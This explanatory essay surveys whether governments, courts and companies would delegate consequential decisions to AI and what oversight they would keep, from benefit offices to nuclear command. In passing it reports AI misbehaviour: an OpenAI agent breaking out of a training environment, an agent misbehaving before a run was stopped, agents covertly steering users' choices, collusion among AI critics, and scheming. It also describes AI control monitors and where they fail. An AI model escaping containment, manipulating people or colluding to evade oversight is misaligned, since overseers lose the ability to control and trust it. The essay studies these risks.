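# Would governments, courts and companies hand consequential decisions to AI, and how much oversight would they keep?

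## What it means to delegate a decision

An institution delegates a decision to an AI system when it lets the system's output take effect without a person deciding the case. It consults the system when a person takes the output as advice, makes the decision and answers for it. Neither arrangement is new, since welfare offices and courts have used scoring software for years. Newer systems can also read a whole case file, weigh it and draft a decision with reasons, in almost any office that works mainly with documents. Some people expect institutions to go on consulting these systems and keep the power to decide, while others expect that people will gradually lose that power even though they still sign the decisions.

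### Which decisions are consequential

A decision is consequential when it affects someone's rights, life or liberty, or involves large sums of money. The harder it is to undo, the more consequential it is. An office that wrongly refuses someone a bus pass can issue one later, but it cannot reverse a wrongful deportation so easily.

Canada has turned this idea into a four-level scale. Federal departments must complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* before they use a decision system. The tool assigns the system a level by scoring its likely effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, including how long those effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. In the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, decisions on the lowest level tend to have effects that are "reversible and brief",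 and those on the highest "irreversible and perpetual". A department may let the system decide with nobody directly involved on the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision on the upper two.

Companies face the same question about their internal decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, singles out approvals whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong. Examples include releasing a new AI model and loosening the oversight of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

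Some automation involves no decision. Turning away everyone under 18 because a regulation sets that age requires no judgement from a program, since the legislature has already made the decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes such programs from the directive.

### Four steps from consultation to delegation

Suppose a woman claims housing benefit at the higher rate for people who live alone, but an old tenancy record lists a second adult at her address. The benefits office has to judge whether she lives alone, and it could use an AI system at any of four steps.

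1. The system informs. It gathers the tenancy record, the claimant's statement and her past claims into a summary. An officer reads it and decides.
2. The system recommends. It adds a proposal to refuse the higher rate. Nothing happens until the officer approves, changes or rejects it.
3. The system decides unless a person vetoes. The refusal goes out after five working days unless an officer stops it.
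4. The system decides alone. The refusal goes out at once, and no officer sees the claim unless the claimant appeals.

Consultation becomes delegation between the second step and the third. If the officer does nothing, whether through absence or overwork, the refusal is held up at the second step but goes through at the third. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that letting an AI act directly can change the speed, scope and reversibility of the consequences, and that it removes a chance to review them beforehand.

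Two common phrases describe these steps. A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, as at the first two steps. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts while a person watches and can intervene, as at the third. Pistillo and colleagues recount a relatively good example of the second arrangement at OpenAI. An automated monitor flagged an AI agent's misbehaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the agent could keep working until the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

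In practice, software and officials can each handle part of a decision. The software might determine on its own that two adults share an address, and leave an officer to apply the benefit rules to that finding. The officer makes the final decision, but the software has already made the only hard judgement. Even a summary can affect the outcome if it omits a letter from the landlord, which is presumably why Canada's guide counts a summary written for an officer as partial automation. So it is safer to ask about each decision right separately: who may propose, who may approve, and who may veto, reverse or stop.

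### Approving without examining

An officer who approves the system's outputs without examining them is rubber-stamping. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, the officer follows the system's advice to refuse the higher rate, even though the file contains proof that the second adult moved out. In an error of omission, the officer fails to notice that a claimant qualifies for a disability supplement because the system raised no alert. Green also cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

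People also rubber-stamp decisions because of pressure at work. Between 2014 and 2019, according to the civil-society report series GISWatch, Polish job centres used a program that scored unemployed people's answers and assigned each person a profile, which determined the help they could apply for. The ministry intended the program to be advisory, and clerks could reject its result. Early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest they rejected it in just under 1 in 100 cases, mostly because they lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but also because they feared trouble with their supervisors.

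That figure is an override rate: the share of a system's recommendations that people reject or change. It is the easiest measure of human control to collect, and on its own it means very little. Suppose a system errs in 1% of claims and the officers catch every error. They override 1% of its recommendations. Now suppose it errs in 10% of claims and the officers catch one error in ten. They again override 1%, and 9% of claimants get a wrong decision with an officer's name on it. More generally, if *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that officers catch, and *f* the share of right ones that they reject by mistake, then

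override rate = *wc* + (1 − *w*)*f*.

The override rate is a single observed number, so it isn't enough to work out three unknowns. A high rate also doesn't prove that people are checking the advice well. Green finds that people often discount accurate advice and follow inaccurate advice, so some overrides make a decision worse.

To tell careful checking from rubber-stamping, an institution needs cases where it already knows the answer. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies plant flawed proposals among the real ones and count how many the human approvers reject, much as the US Transportation Security Administration adds fictitious weapons to airport screeners' X-ray images. The test measures *c* directly, but it probably makes reviewers look somewhat more careful than they are, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

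There is little disagreement about what an approver needs in order to do better. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) calls for someone who can inspect the evidence and the objections, request further checks, and override or escalate the decision. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) adds that the approver needs the time and the incentive to contest the output. The Polish clerks could override the output but had neither the time nor the incentive to contest it.

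### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In one of its examples, shareholders have formal authority over a board, but the company's top executives may dominate the board, and those executives in turn often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

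Their explanation does not rest on laziness. A superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates. At least one would be a disaster, so the superior would sooner do nothing than pick blindly. With effort, she learns which project is best for her with probability *E*, and it brings her a profit *B*. The subordinate learns the facts with probability *e* and proposes his own favourite. Their interests overlap only in part, so his favourite brings her *αB* on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1. Her expected payoff, before the cost of her own effort, is

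*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

When she knows the facts, she chooses for herself. When she doesn't, she accepts his proposal, because *αB* is more than she could expect from doing nothing or guessing. In that case she keeps the right to overrule him but has no good reason to, so real authority passes to him.

The same formula shows how much checking is worth to her. If checking informs her, she gets a certain *B* instead of an expected *eαB*, a gain of (1 − *αe*)*B*. With a middling subordinate, with *α* and *e* both at 0.6, the gain is 64% of *B*. With an excellent one, with both at 0.95, it drops to about 10%. If the subordinate is an AI system, the model predicts that conscientious officials will check less as the system improves. But the gain also grows with *B*, so a superior has more reason to check the most important decisions carefully.

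Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency also weaken a superior's control. A superior who oversees many subordinates learns less about each proposal, and one who must act soon investigates only briefly. They also analyse "contingent delegation", which closely resembles the third of the four steps. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior can halt the project afterwards, but only at some loss to herself. She halts it only when she would lose more by letting it continue. In the benefits office, an officer who must write a memo to stop each letter will probably let a small error stand.

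Some of this does not apply to AI. Human subordinates put less effort into gathering information when they expect to be overruled, so a boss may give them formal authority to keep them motivated. An AI system presumably needs no such motivation, which removes one of the classic reasons for delegating formally. Overload and urgency still apply, and they shift real authority without changing the rules. The right to refuse is useful even to an uninformed superior. Aghion and Tirole note that when a bad proposal could do real harm, she can withhold approval until the subordinate rules out that harm with evidence she can verify.

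*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to the AI systems that companies buy for advice. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still approve the decisions. Some of that authority may belong to the vendor, whose training determines which recommendations the system will readily make. There is a little experimental evidence of such influence. In a trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues, participants' AI agents had covert instructions to favour one option, and participants chose it 86% of the time. The size of the effect depends on how often they would have chosen that option anyway.

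Whether institutions would delegate a decision is two questions. The first is whether a law, contract or procedure lets the system's output take effect without a person's decision. The second is who determines the outcome in practice. A benefits office may require a person to decide each claim and still have software settle nearly all of them. It may also permit automatic decisions while officers who distrust the software redo the work by hand. Green surveyed 41 policies on the human oversight of government algorithms, and 20 of them restrict or attach conditions to decisions made "solely" by automated means. Read literally, such a rule no longer applies once a person clicks "approve", so some regulators now ask whether the human involvement was meaningful. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses the term "decision-handoff" for AI making decisions in practice, whoever formally approves them.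 He distinguishes it from "trust-handoff", which means relying on AI systems that could do serious harm if they chose to.

### Five features that separate the cases

A missile crew, a judge and a claims handler differ in how far they can keep decisions in human hands. Much of the difference comes from five features of their work: how fast they must decide, how many decisions they make, how easily a decision can be reversed, how easily an answer can be checked, and who takes the blame for an error.

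If a decision must be made in seconds, a person who has to approve it may have time only to react by reflex. Volume can also leave too little time for review, even when there is no deadline. According to Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors at the AI company Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. A benefits office with too few officers has the same problem on a smaller scale, even if it has a month for each claim.

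*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how to hand tasks to AI agents, treats reversibility and ease of checking as properties of the task itself. It would put stricter limits on sending an email than on drafting one, because sending can't be undone. A computer can easily check a mathematical proof, even one that was hard to find, but open-ended research requires extensive review or a great deal of trust. Within a single benefit claim, an officer can confirm the sum in a minute but may need a home visit to establish whether the claimant lives alone.

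Blame is the least technical of the five and the hardest to predict. Green argues that oversight rules let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for a faulty system to the front-line worker who approved its output, even though that worker may have had no practical way to catch the fault. Fear of blame can keep a person in charge if a minister or a judge does not want to answer for a machine's mistake. In the Polish job centres, it instead gave clerks a reason to accept the program's result, because they risked a supervisor's questions if they overrode it and the decision went wrong, but could blame the program if they had followed it.

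## The claim that institutions will consult AI and keep the decision

People who expect institutions to keep the power to decide usually argue from history. Political leaders have relied on computers to warn them of a missile attack but have kept the launch decision, and managers of space programmes have approved designs they could not have drawn up themselves. They expect AI to be another expert adviser, though an unusually good one.

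No earlier adviser was better than its clients at nearly every kind of thinking. For the claim to hold even for such an adviser, five things must be true:

1. An institution can keep the job of drafting plans apart from the job of choosing one.
2. People can choose sensibly among plans they could not have drafted, as long as other AI systems point out the flaws.
3. AI systems can carry out a plan within limits on scope, money and time, and people can stop or correct them.
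4. An institution that works this way does not lose out to rivals that let AI decide.
5. The people in charge want to keep the decision.

History mostly supports the idea that leaders want to keep the decision. It is less clear whether they can keep it, and what they would lose by doing so. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that they can, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that giving up control would usually be bad business.

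### Competing planners and a human choice

Drexler describes this arrangement in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which collects 27 of his essays on what people could do with very capable AI. The arrangement copies how large organisations already run ambitious projects. Suppose a health ministry wants a factory that can produce vaccines quickly in an epidemic. Several AI systems draft competing plans, and others criticise them. The minister compares the plans with help from AI advisers, which explain the flaws and trade-offs, and chooses one. Specialised systems then carry out separate parts of it. One may only order equipment from approved suppliers, for up to €40 million, and another may only schedule the builders. Other systems monitor the work, and the ministry revises the plan when they report problems.

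In an earlier paper Drexler called this an "open agency", in contrast to a single AI agent that makes its own plans and acts on them. People supply the goals, and they can read the plans because the planners must write them down for other systems to criticise. Most plans are rejected, and a badly explained plan is likely to be one of them.

Drexler thinks this works however able the AI becomes, because a superhuman system can fill any role in the arrangement. The usual worry is that such a system would resist correction and gather power, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch the system off. Drexler accepts that reasoning for a system that pursues an open-ended goal. But a system told to buy equipment by June for at most €40 million has finished once the equipment arrives, and it does the job better if it spends less. He also doesn't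 think intelligence brings a will to survive. Animals have one because evolution weeded out those that lacked it, whereas developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks.

The critics might still collude with the planners. To make this harder, Drexler proposes giving them opposing jobs and different training, and limiting how they communicate. The ministry then doesn't have to trust any single system. These measures address deliberate collusion better than shared ignorance. If developers train rival models on much the same text by much the same methods, the critics may miss the same flaws as the planners.

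Drexler uses spacecraft to show that people can direct work beyond their own understanding. Nobody at a space agency understands the whole of a Moon mission, yet the spacecraft arrives. The example supports his point, but a space agency soon finds out whether its engineers were right, because the rocket either flies or explodes, whereas the faults in a pension reform can take twenty years to appear. Until then, the minister has only the AI critics' assessments to judge whether the AI planners were right. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she has formal authority throughout, but she has real authority only if those assessments give her enough information to disagree.

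Drexler makes an exception for tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving, where one system can sensibly plan and act by itself. He also says he is describing options, not predicting what institutions will do. A reader could accept his whole design and still expect most institutions to skip it because it is slow or expensive. Drexler addresses this objection in his earlier paper, where he argues that merging planning, choosing and auditing into one opaque process would be costly and simplify very little, but he gives no figures.

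### Why keeping control might pay

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They predict that AI will have large effects, but over decades, and that people will stay in control. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They think market forces will drive most of this shift because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

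They do not expect people to approve every decision. In most settings, they warn, approval case by case throws away much of the benefit of automation. The approver then either becomes a rubber stamp or loses to a less safe competitor. They regard it as one extreme, with complete reliance on the AI's own good behaviour at the other, and they list many forms of control in between:

- Auditors test a system before an institution uses it, and again at intervals.
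- Monitors alert a person when the system departs from its expected behaviour.
- Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a safety threshold.
- Access rules give it only the data and tools that its task requires.
- Designers make its actions reversible where they can.
- The system itself passes uncertain or risky cases to a person.

Nuclear reactors illustrate the mixture. Narrow automatic systems handle what happens too fast for people, while operators control the plant as a whole.

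This is a weaker claim than Drexler's, because his minister chooses the plan herself. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's arrangement, a benefits office could let software decide most cases while officials audit samples and handle the doubtful ones. The officials could still set the rules and switch the software off, but they would have delegated the ordinary decisions.

The market argument also depends on how good the AI is. As in the override-rate formula, *w* is the share of wrong recommendations and *c* the share of those that reviewers catch. Let *L* be what an error costs the institution and *k* the cost of reviewing one case. Leaving aside good recommendations that the reviewer rejects by mistake, review pays for itself when

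*wcL* > *k*.

Suppose an error costs £1,000, a review costs £20 and reviewers catch half the errors. If the system errs in 10% of cases, each review saves £50 on average and is worth paying for. If it errs in 0.1%, each review saves only 50p on average, and the institution has a financial reason to stop. But if an error would cost £10 million, a review at that same 0.1% error rate still saves £5,000 on average. So as AI improves, market forces should lead institutions to drop human review of small decisions and keep it for very large ones, unless the remaining errors become too subtle for reviewers to catch.

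*L* also counts only the institution's own losses. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim and the customer gives up, the customer bears the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem and want regulation to make companies bear the losses they cause. They think self-driving cars show the market and regulators working together. Cruise and Uber took more risks than Waymo; Cruise lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Waymo led the field. But a crash is easy to see and trace. They concede that social media did not follow this pattern, since it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed anyone. Harm from a wrongly refused benefit is probably easier to prove than that, but harder to prove than harm from a crash. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis.

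Their confidence also depends on a prediction about what AI will be able to do. In chess, they write, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than defer to it, but they expect few other important tasks to become like chess. They predict that AI will not clearly beat trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI did forecast much better than ministers and their staff, a minister who overruled it would usually be making a mistake. And if it could persuade people to act against their own interests, it would not be safe to use as an adviser.

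Mathematics has since become more like chess. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in the field. Landymore (2026) says in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the proof threw mathematicians into disarray. This weakens the general forecast that AI would far surpass people in only a few demanding tasks. It is weaker evidence about government, because mathematicians can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, and nobody can check a forecast of next year's election that way. The two also expected AI to take over AI research gradually, with no sudden moment when systems begin to improve themselves. By the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was worried enough about such a moment to call for a speed limit on AI development.

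### How competition could push people out

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) agree in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions with strict human oversight will lose to those without it. But they do not expect institutions to settle on a mix of audits and monitors. They argue that AI will work too fast, on too large a scale and in too complex a way for people to oversee it closely, and that the companies that cede the most control to it will have the advantage.

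A bank could give up its lending decisions through a series of sensible steps, without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose its loan officers approve every loan, while a rival lets AI approve small ones and answers customers in a minute. The bank copies its rival. A year later the rival raises the limit on loans that AI can approve, and the bank does the same. Meanwhile, the bank hires fewer junior officers, so after ten years it has few people who could judge a large loan without the AI.

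Governments have further reasons to rely on AI, since they compete with other states and AI costs less than officials do. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems, if the government can control them, do not take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders on principle. That makes AI attractive to rulers but also removes a check on their power, since a soldier or a clerk can refuse. Politicians might consult AI at every stage, asking it which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means, while still passing the laws themselves.

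The larger argument is that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. States that live off oil revenue need their citizens less, and are often less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues fear the same will happen everywhere once AI does most of the work. Regulation may not prevent this, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing regulators. If the state instead taxes AI and supports everyone from the proceeds, citizens depend on the state for support and it no longer needs their money.

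This argument is theoretical, and it fits some institutions much better than others. A bank can lose customers to a faster bank within months, but benefits offices and criminal courts have no competitors. They are under pressure from backlogs and budgets instead, which a government can relieve by hiring people if it is willing to pay. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that companies in industries such as aviation and meatpacking once competed by cutting corners on safety, until regulation stopped them. Kulveit and colleagues are right only if AI weakens regulators as well as giving companies a reason to hand over decisions.

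### The child king and the vizier

A person could also study every proposal carefully and still not be the one deciding. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Kokotajlo compares decision-handoff to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but an outsider who wants to predict whether the kingdom will go to war or change its taxes should study the vizier's mind rather than the king's.

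His example comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by his group, the AI Futures Project. A human committee has authority over an army of superintelligent systems, which negotiate a complex treaty with China. The committee does not object, because whenever it did in the past, the AI patiently explained why it was wrong and the committee came to agree, so objecting only caused delay. Its members used to examine the proposals and were convinced each time, so they aren't approving the treaty out of laziness or overwork.

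Trust-handoff can happen while people still make the decisions. Suppose an AI company lets a very capable system run the security of its own data centres. The system could then do enormous damage, and the company is relying on it not to. Executives may still make every important decision, and the system may carry out their orders. Kokotajlo finds it hard to imagine the reverse, in which AI makes all the important decisions but other safeguards are so good that it could not seize power if it tried.

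He also argues that people could trust an AI system to obey them and still have good reason not to let it decide. A nonprofit's board, for example, may be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie or refuse to resign, but not hire her because she would take the organisation in a direction the board dislikes.

Kokotajlo's group expects most of the powerful people in charge of AI programmes to trust AI too early, while the danger still outweighs the benefit, and to hand it decisions too late, keeping a person in the loop long after that person has become mostly a hindrance. Kokotajlo says the group is not confident of this. If the group is right, leaders will cling to decisions, as some people expect, but doing so won't make anyone much safer.

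A reader objected in a comment under the essay that both concepts are slippery and, in a loose sense, unfalsifiable. All the employees of a company could destroy it if they acted together, but nobody says that the shareholders have "handed off trust" to them. If trust-handoff includes every case where AI systems could do great harm by coordinating, then any automated economy qualifies, and the forecast comes true almost by definition. Someone could defend that mild version when challenged, then go back to predicting something reckless. The reader would rather ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks and balances are, and whether one AI system holds power or many competing ones do. Kokotajlo replied by denying that the concepts are unfalsifiable, but he agreed that they should be easier to measure.

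The objection is stronger against trust-handoff than against decision-handoff. The vizier comparison implies a rough test of who is in charge, which is whether the AI's view predicts the outcome better than the official's does. Only disagreements are informative, since either view predicts the result when the two agree from the start. An institution could have officials write down their own conclusions before they see the AI's, then count how often each one prevails when they differ. Another reader pointed out that an official could pass this test without being in charge. A president who makes all his own decisions from an AI's briefings may have handed over the judgement before he forms a view, which the reader called "epistemic handoff".

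### Handing over on purpose

Some writers think people should eventually choose to hand many decisions to AI. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue for one version of this in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. Redwood works on AI control, which means safeguards designed to hold even if an AI system tries to get round them. Greenblatt and Stastny argue that these safeguards stop working once systems are capable enough, and that refusing to defer becomes steadily less competitive. This contradicts Drexler's view that a good structure makes even very powerful systems safe to use.

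The essay describes a handover in which AI would do nearly all the work of building and aligning its successors, dealing with outside threats and choosing strategy. People would first need good evidence that the systems are not secretly working against them. The systems would also have to be wise and competent at work that nobody can easily check. This is a demanding condition, because developers find it hardest to train and test AI on such work. The essay recommends deferring to systems no more capable than top human experts, since more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming. The systems given this role would then improve the next generation's judgement and reliability as well as its ability.

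Redwood Research's essay gives the AI an above 90% chance of managing the risks, with a question mark after the figure, if it has a good start and perhaps a month's lead over rivals. Most of the danger lies in getting that good start. The essay treats a rushed handover as a hugely risky last resort and buying more time as a much better option. Under its proposal, people would give up nearly all decisions except the largest, such as how to govern the Earth in the long run, and the AI would remain open to correction by a human institution.

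Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, goes much further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post for the research group Forethought. The blogger wants AI to make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones, because it could be more virtuous than people, far more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with a period of very rapid change. The systems would first have to be free of hidden schemes, good at moral philosophy, willing to change their values for good reasons, consistent in their preferences, intelligent enough for the decisions in question, and tested on less important ones such as running a company. The blogger also wants a trial period before the handover, when people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

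Bentham's Bulldog responds to the objection that this would take away people's say by arguing that representative democracy is already a kind of handover. But voters can remove a representative at the next election, while removing an AI would have to go through the legal system, which AI eventually controls in the post's scenario. The condition on philosophy is also hard to check, because if the AI reaches moral conclusions that most people reject, they cannot easily tell whether it has superior insight or a fault in its training. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers, but they disagree with one another about most of the questions at issue.

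Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the heads of OpenAI, argued against handing control to AI in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its future, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They also argue that good values might not make a handover safe. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they think even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control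 if it were far beyond human understanding.

A public promise is weak evidence of what a company will do, particularly when, as Constantin notes, it leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. What the companies have already given up is better evidence. Constantin also reports that OpenAI suspended training and testing of its strongest models in September, after one of its agents broke out of a closed training environment. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position. According to Landymore, Anthropic has postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These steps show that a leading company can slow down for safety while its rivals are close, but the delays are short. OpenAI itself argues for shared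 rules because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind, and Kulveit and colleagues make much the same argument.

Almost no AI industry leader openly favours giving up control. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Meta's Alexandr Wang all want people to keep authority over society's future, but differ on whether people might surrender it or be unable to exercise it. The wish to keep the decision, the fifth item on the list above, is therefore the least disputed part of the claim.

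### What would count as evidence

Many facts about an institution are consistent with all of these views. Examples include a low override rate and a law that requires a human signature, since a person can sign a decision without having made it. Disagreements, failures and what institutions do after a failure are more useful evidence.

| View | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
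| People can choose among AI plans (Drexler) | Officials who disagree with the AI often prevail, and critics from outside the planning system find serious flaws | The AI's choice nearly always wins, or every option comes from one system |
| Control pays (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Institutions that drop controls lose money, lawsuits or licences, and restore them | They save money while other people bear the losses |
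| Competition removes people (Kulveit and colleagues) | Oversight shrinks fastest where rivals or backlogs press hardest, and does not return after failures | Oversight survives for years in fiercely competitive fields |
| Trust goes too early and decisions too late (Kokotajlo, in *Types of Handoff to AIs*) | AI gets access that would allow serious harm while people still approve routine steps | Institutions restrict dangerous access first and give up routine approvals early |
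| Handover can be better (Redwood Research, Bentham's Bulldog) | AI alone does better than people with AI advice, even on decisions that are hard to check | People with AI advice catch serious errors that the AI alone would have made |

Older cases test some of these views better than others. A general who refused to let a 1980s computer launch missiles may have wanted to keep the decision, or may have thought the computer was unreliable. Only the first motive would still apply if the computer were excellent. Failures of oversight are easier to interpret. If an agency let a crude program decide thousands of cases and nobody stopped it for years, the program's intelligence cannot have persuaded the agency to use it.

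## Nuclear weapons and reactors

No government is publicly known to let a computer order a nuclear strike. But computers produce the warning that would prompt the order, and a leader would have only a few minutes to question that warning.

### From a warning to a launch

The American procedure is the best known. Missiles fired from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and the response would go roughly as follows:

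1. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines, and software estimates how many missiles there are and where they are heading. This step is almost entirely automatic.
2. Ground radars pick up the missiles several minutes later. Officers compare the two sets of data and report how confident they are that the attack is real.
3. Commanders brief the president on an emergency call and explain the options, which military planners drew up long before.
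4. The president chooses one, and reads out a code from a card to prove who is speaking.
5. Officers at the Pentagon send the forces a short encrypted order.
6. Missile and submarine crews check the order against codes locked in their safes, then launch. From then on each missile steers itself, and nobody can call it back.

US Strategic Command runs these forces. Part of its mission, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), is to "employ forces, as directed". The chain contains more than 250 separate systems on the ground, at sea, in the air and in space, with varying levels of automation, according to an estimate in an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point.

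### Who can launch

The US president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Neither Congress nor the defence secretary has to agree, and no officer has a veto, although officers are supposed to refuse an unlawful order. Sole authority keeps everyone else from starting a nuclear war, but it does not restrain a president who is mistaken or badly advised.

Below the president, the military's two-person rule bars anyone from handling or launching a nuclear weapon alone. In a missile bunker, two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew in another bunker has to do the same. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a declaration by Nobel laureates that calls on nuclear states to involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear force. In the United States, that would extend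 the rule to the president.

Many weapons also have a coded lock, called a permissive action link. The weapon will not arm until someone enters a code, which the crew receives only with a valid order. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, partly because he worried that allied troops or a rogue officer might use one of the weapons.

Britain has no such locks on its submarine missiles. Instead, each new prime minister writes a letter telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. Leaders in both countries have delegated this decision to human officers because they feared that an attack might leave nobody able to give the order.

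### The false alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. According to an account published by the World Economic Forum (2018), technicians could not find the missiles on their radar screens or telescopes, and Petrov could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines.

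A rough calculation shows why he was right to doubt the computer. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, and the system raised a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. Then even if it never missed a real attack, only about 1 alarm in 100 would be genuine. The reports of four more missiles should not have raised those odds much, since they came from the same satellites and could be caused by the same fault.

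Petrov could not launch anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack. He looked for evidence from separate instruments and considered whether an attack made strategic sense. The warning program could not assess strategy, but a modern AI system could. The case is therefore better evidence for an independent check than for a human one. Much also depended on Petrov's temperament, because a colleague who trusted the computer more might have passed the alarm on.

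### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to delegating retaliation. Its leaders feared that a surprise attack would kill them before they could respond, and in the mid-1980s they introduced a system called Perimeter. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and communication with the high command failed, the authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

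The existence of Perimeter and its command rockets is well established. In 2011 the head of Russia's missile forces said the system was still on duty. The Modern War Institute's essay more cautiously calls it semi-automated and "reportedly maintained". The main dispute is whether duty officers must approve a launch. Some Western accounts describe a "dead hand" that could launch with nobody left to approve it, but Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, said planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Outsiders cannot check how the system works today.

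If Yarynich was right, a machine helped determine when the officers received the authority, and the officers decided whether to use it. He also thought the system made an accidental war less likely, because a leader who was sure of retaliation could wait to see whether a doubtful warning was real instead of launching before the missiles landed.

Other governments may have similar fears. North Korea declared in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". That could mean launch by a machine or by officers with standing orders. According to the Modern War Institute essay, Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and is so far the only state willing to deploy a fully autonomous nuclear weapon. Some American analysts want the United States to build its own AI-enabled dead hand to guarantee retaliation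 and make its threats more credible.

### What governments have promised

The American commitment is section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. Congress declared it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Although the section is enacted law, it is a statement of policy with no prohibition or penalty. It protects human action in carrying out the president's decision, but does not require a person to check the information on which the president decides. Congress also welcomed the use of AI to make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient.

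When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they jointly affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry's account has the same sentence with "stressed" in place of "affirmed", as Pekingnology's side-by-side comparison, *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, shows. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called this the two countries' first such statement. The commitment is a political statement in two press releases and does not legally bind either country.

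A year later, the UN General Assembly went further in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demanded human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. It also urged nuclear states to declare that AI in these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution, which is not binding, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, but China did not.

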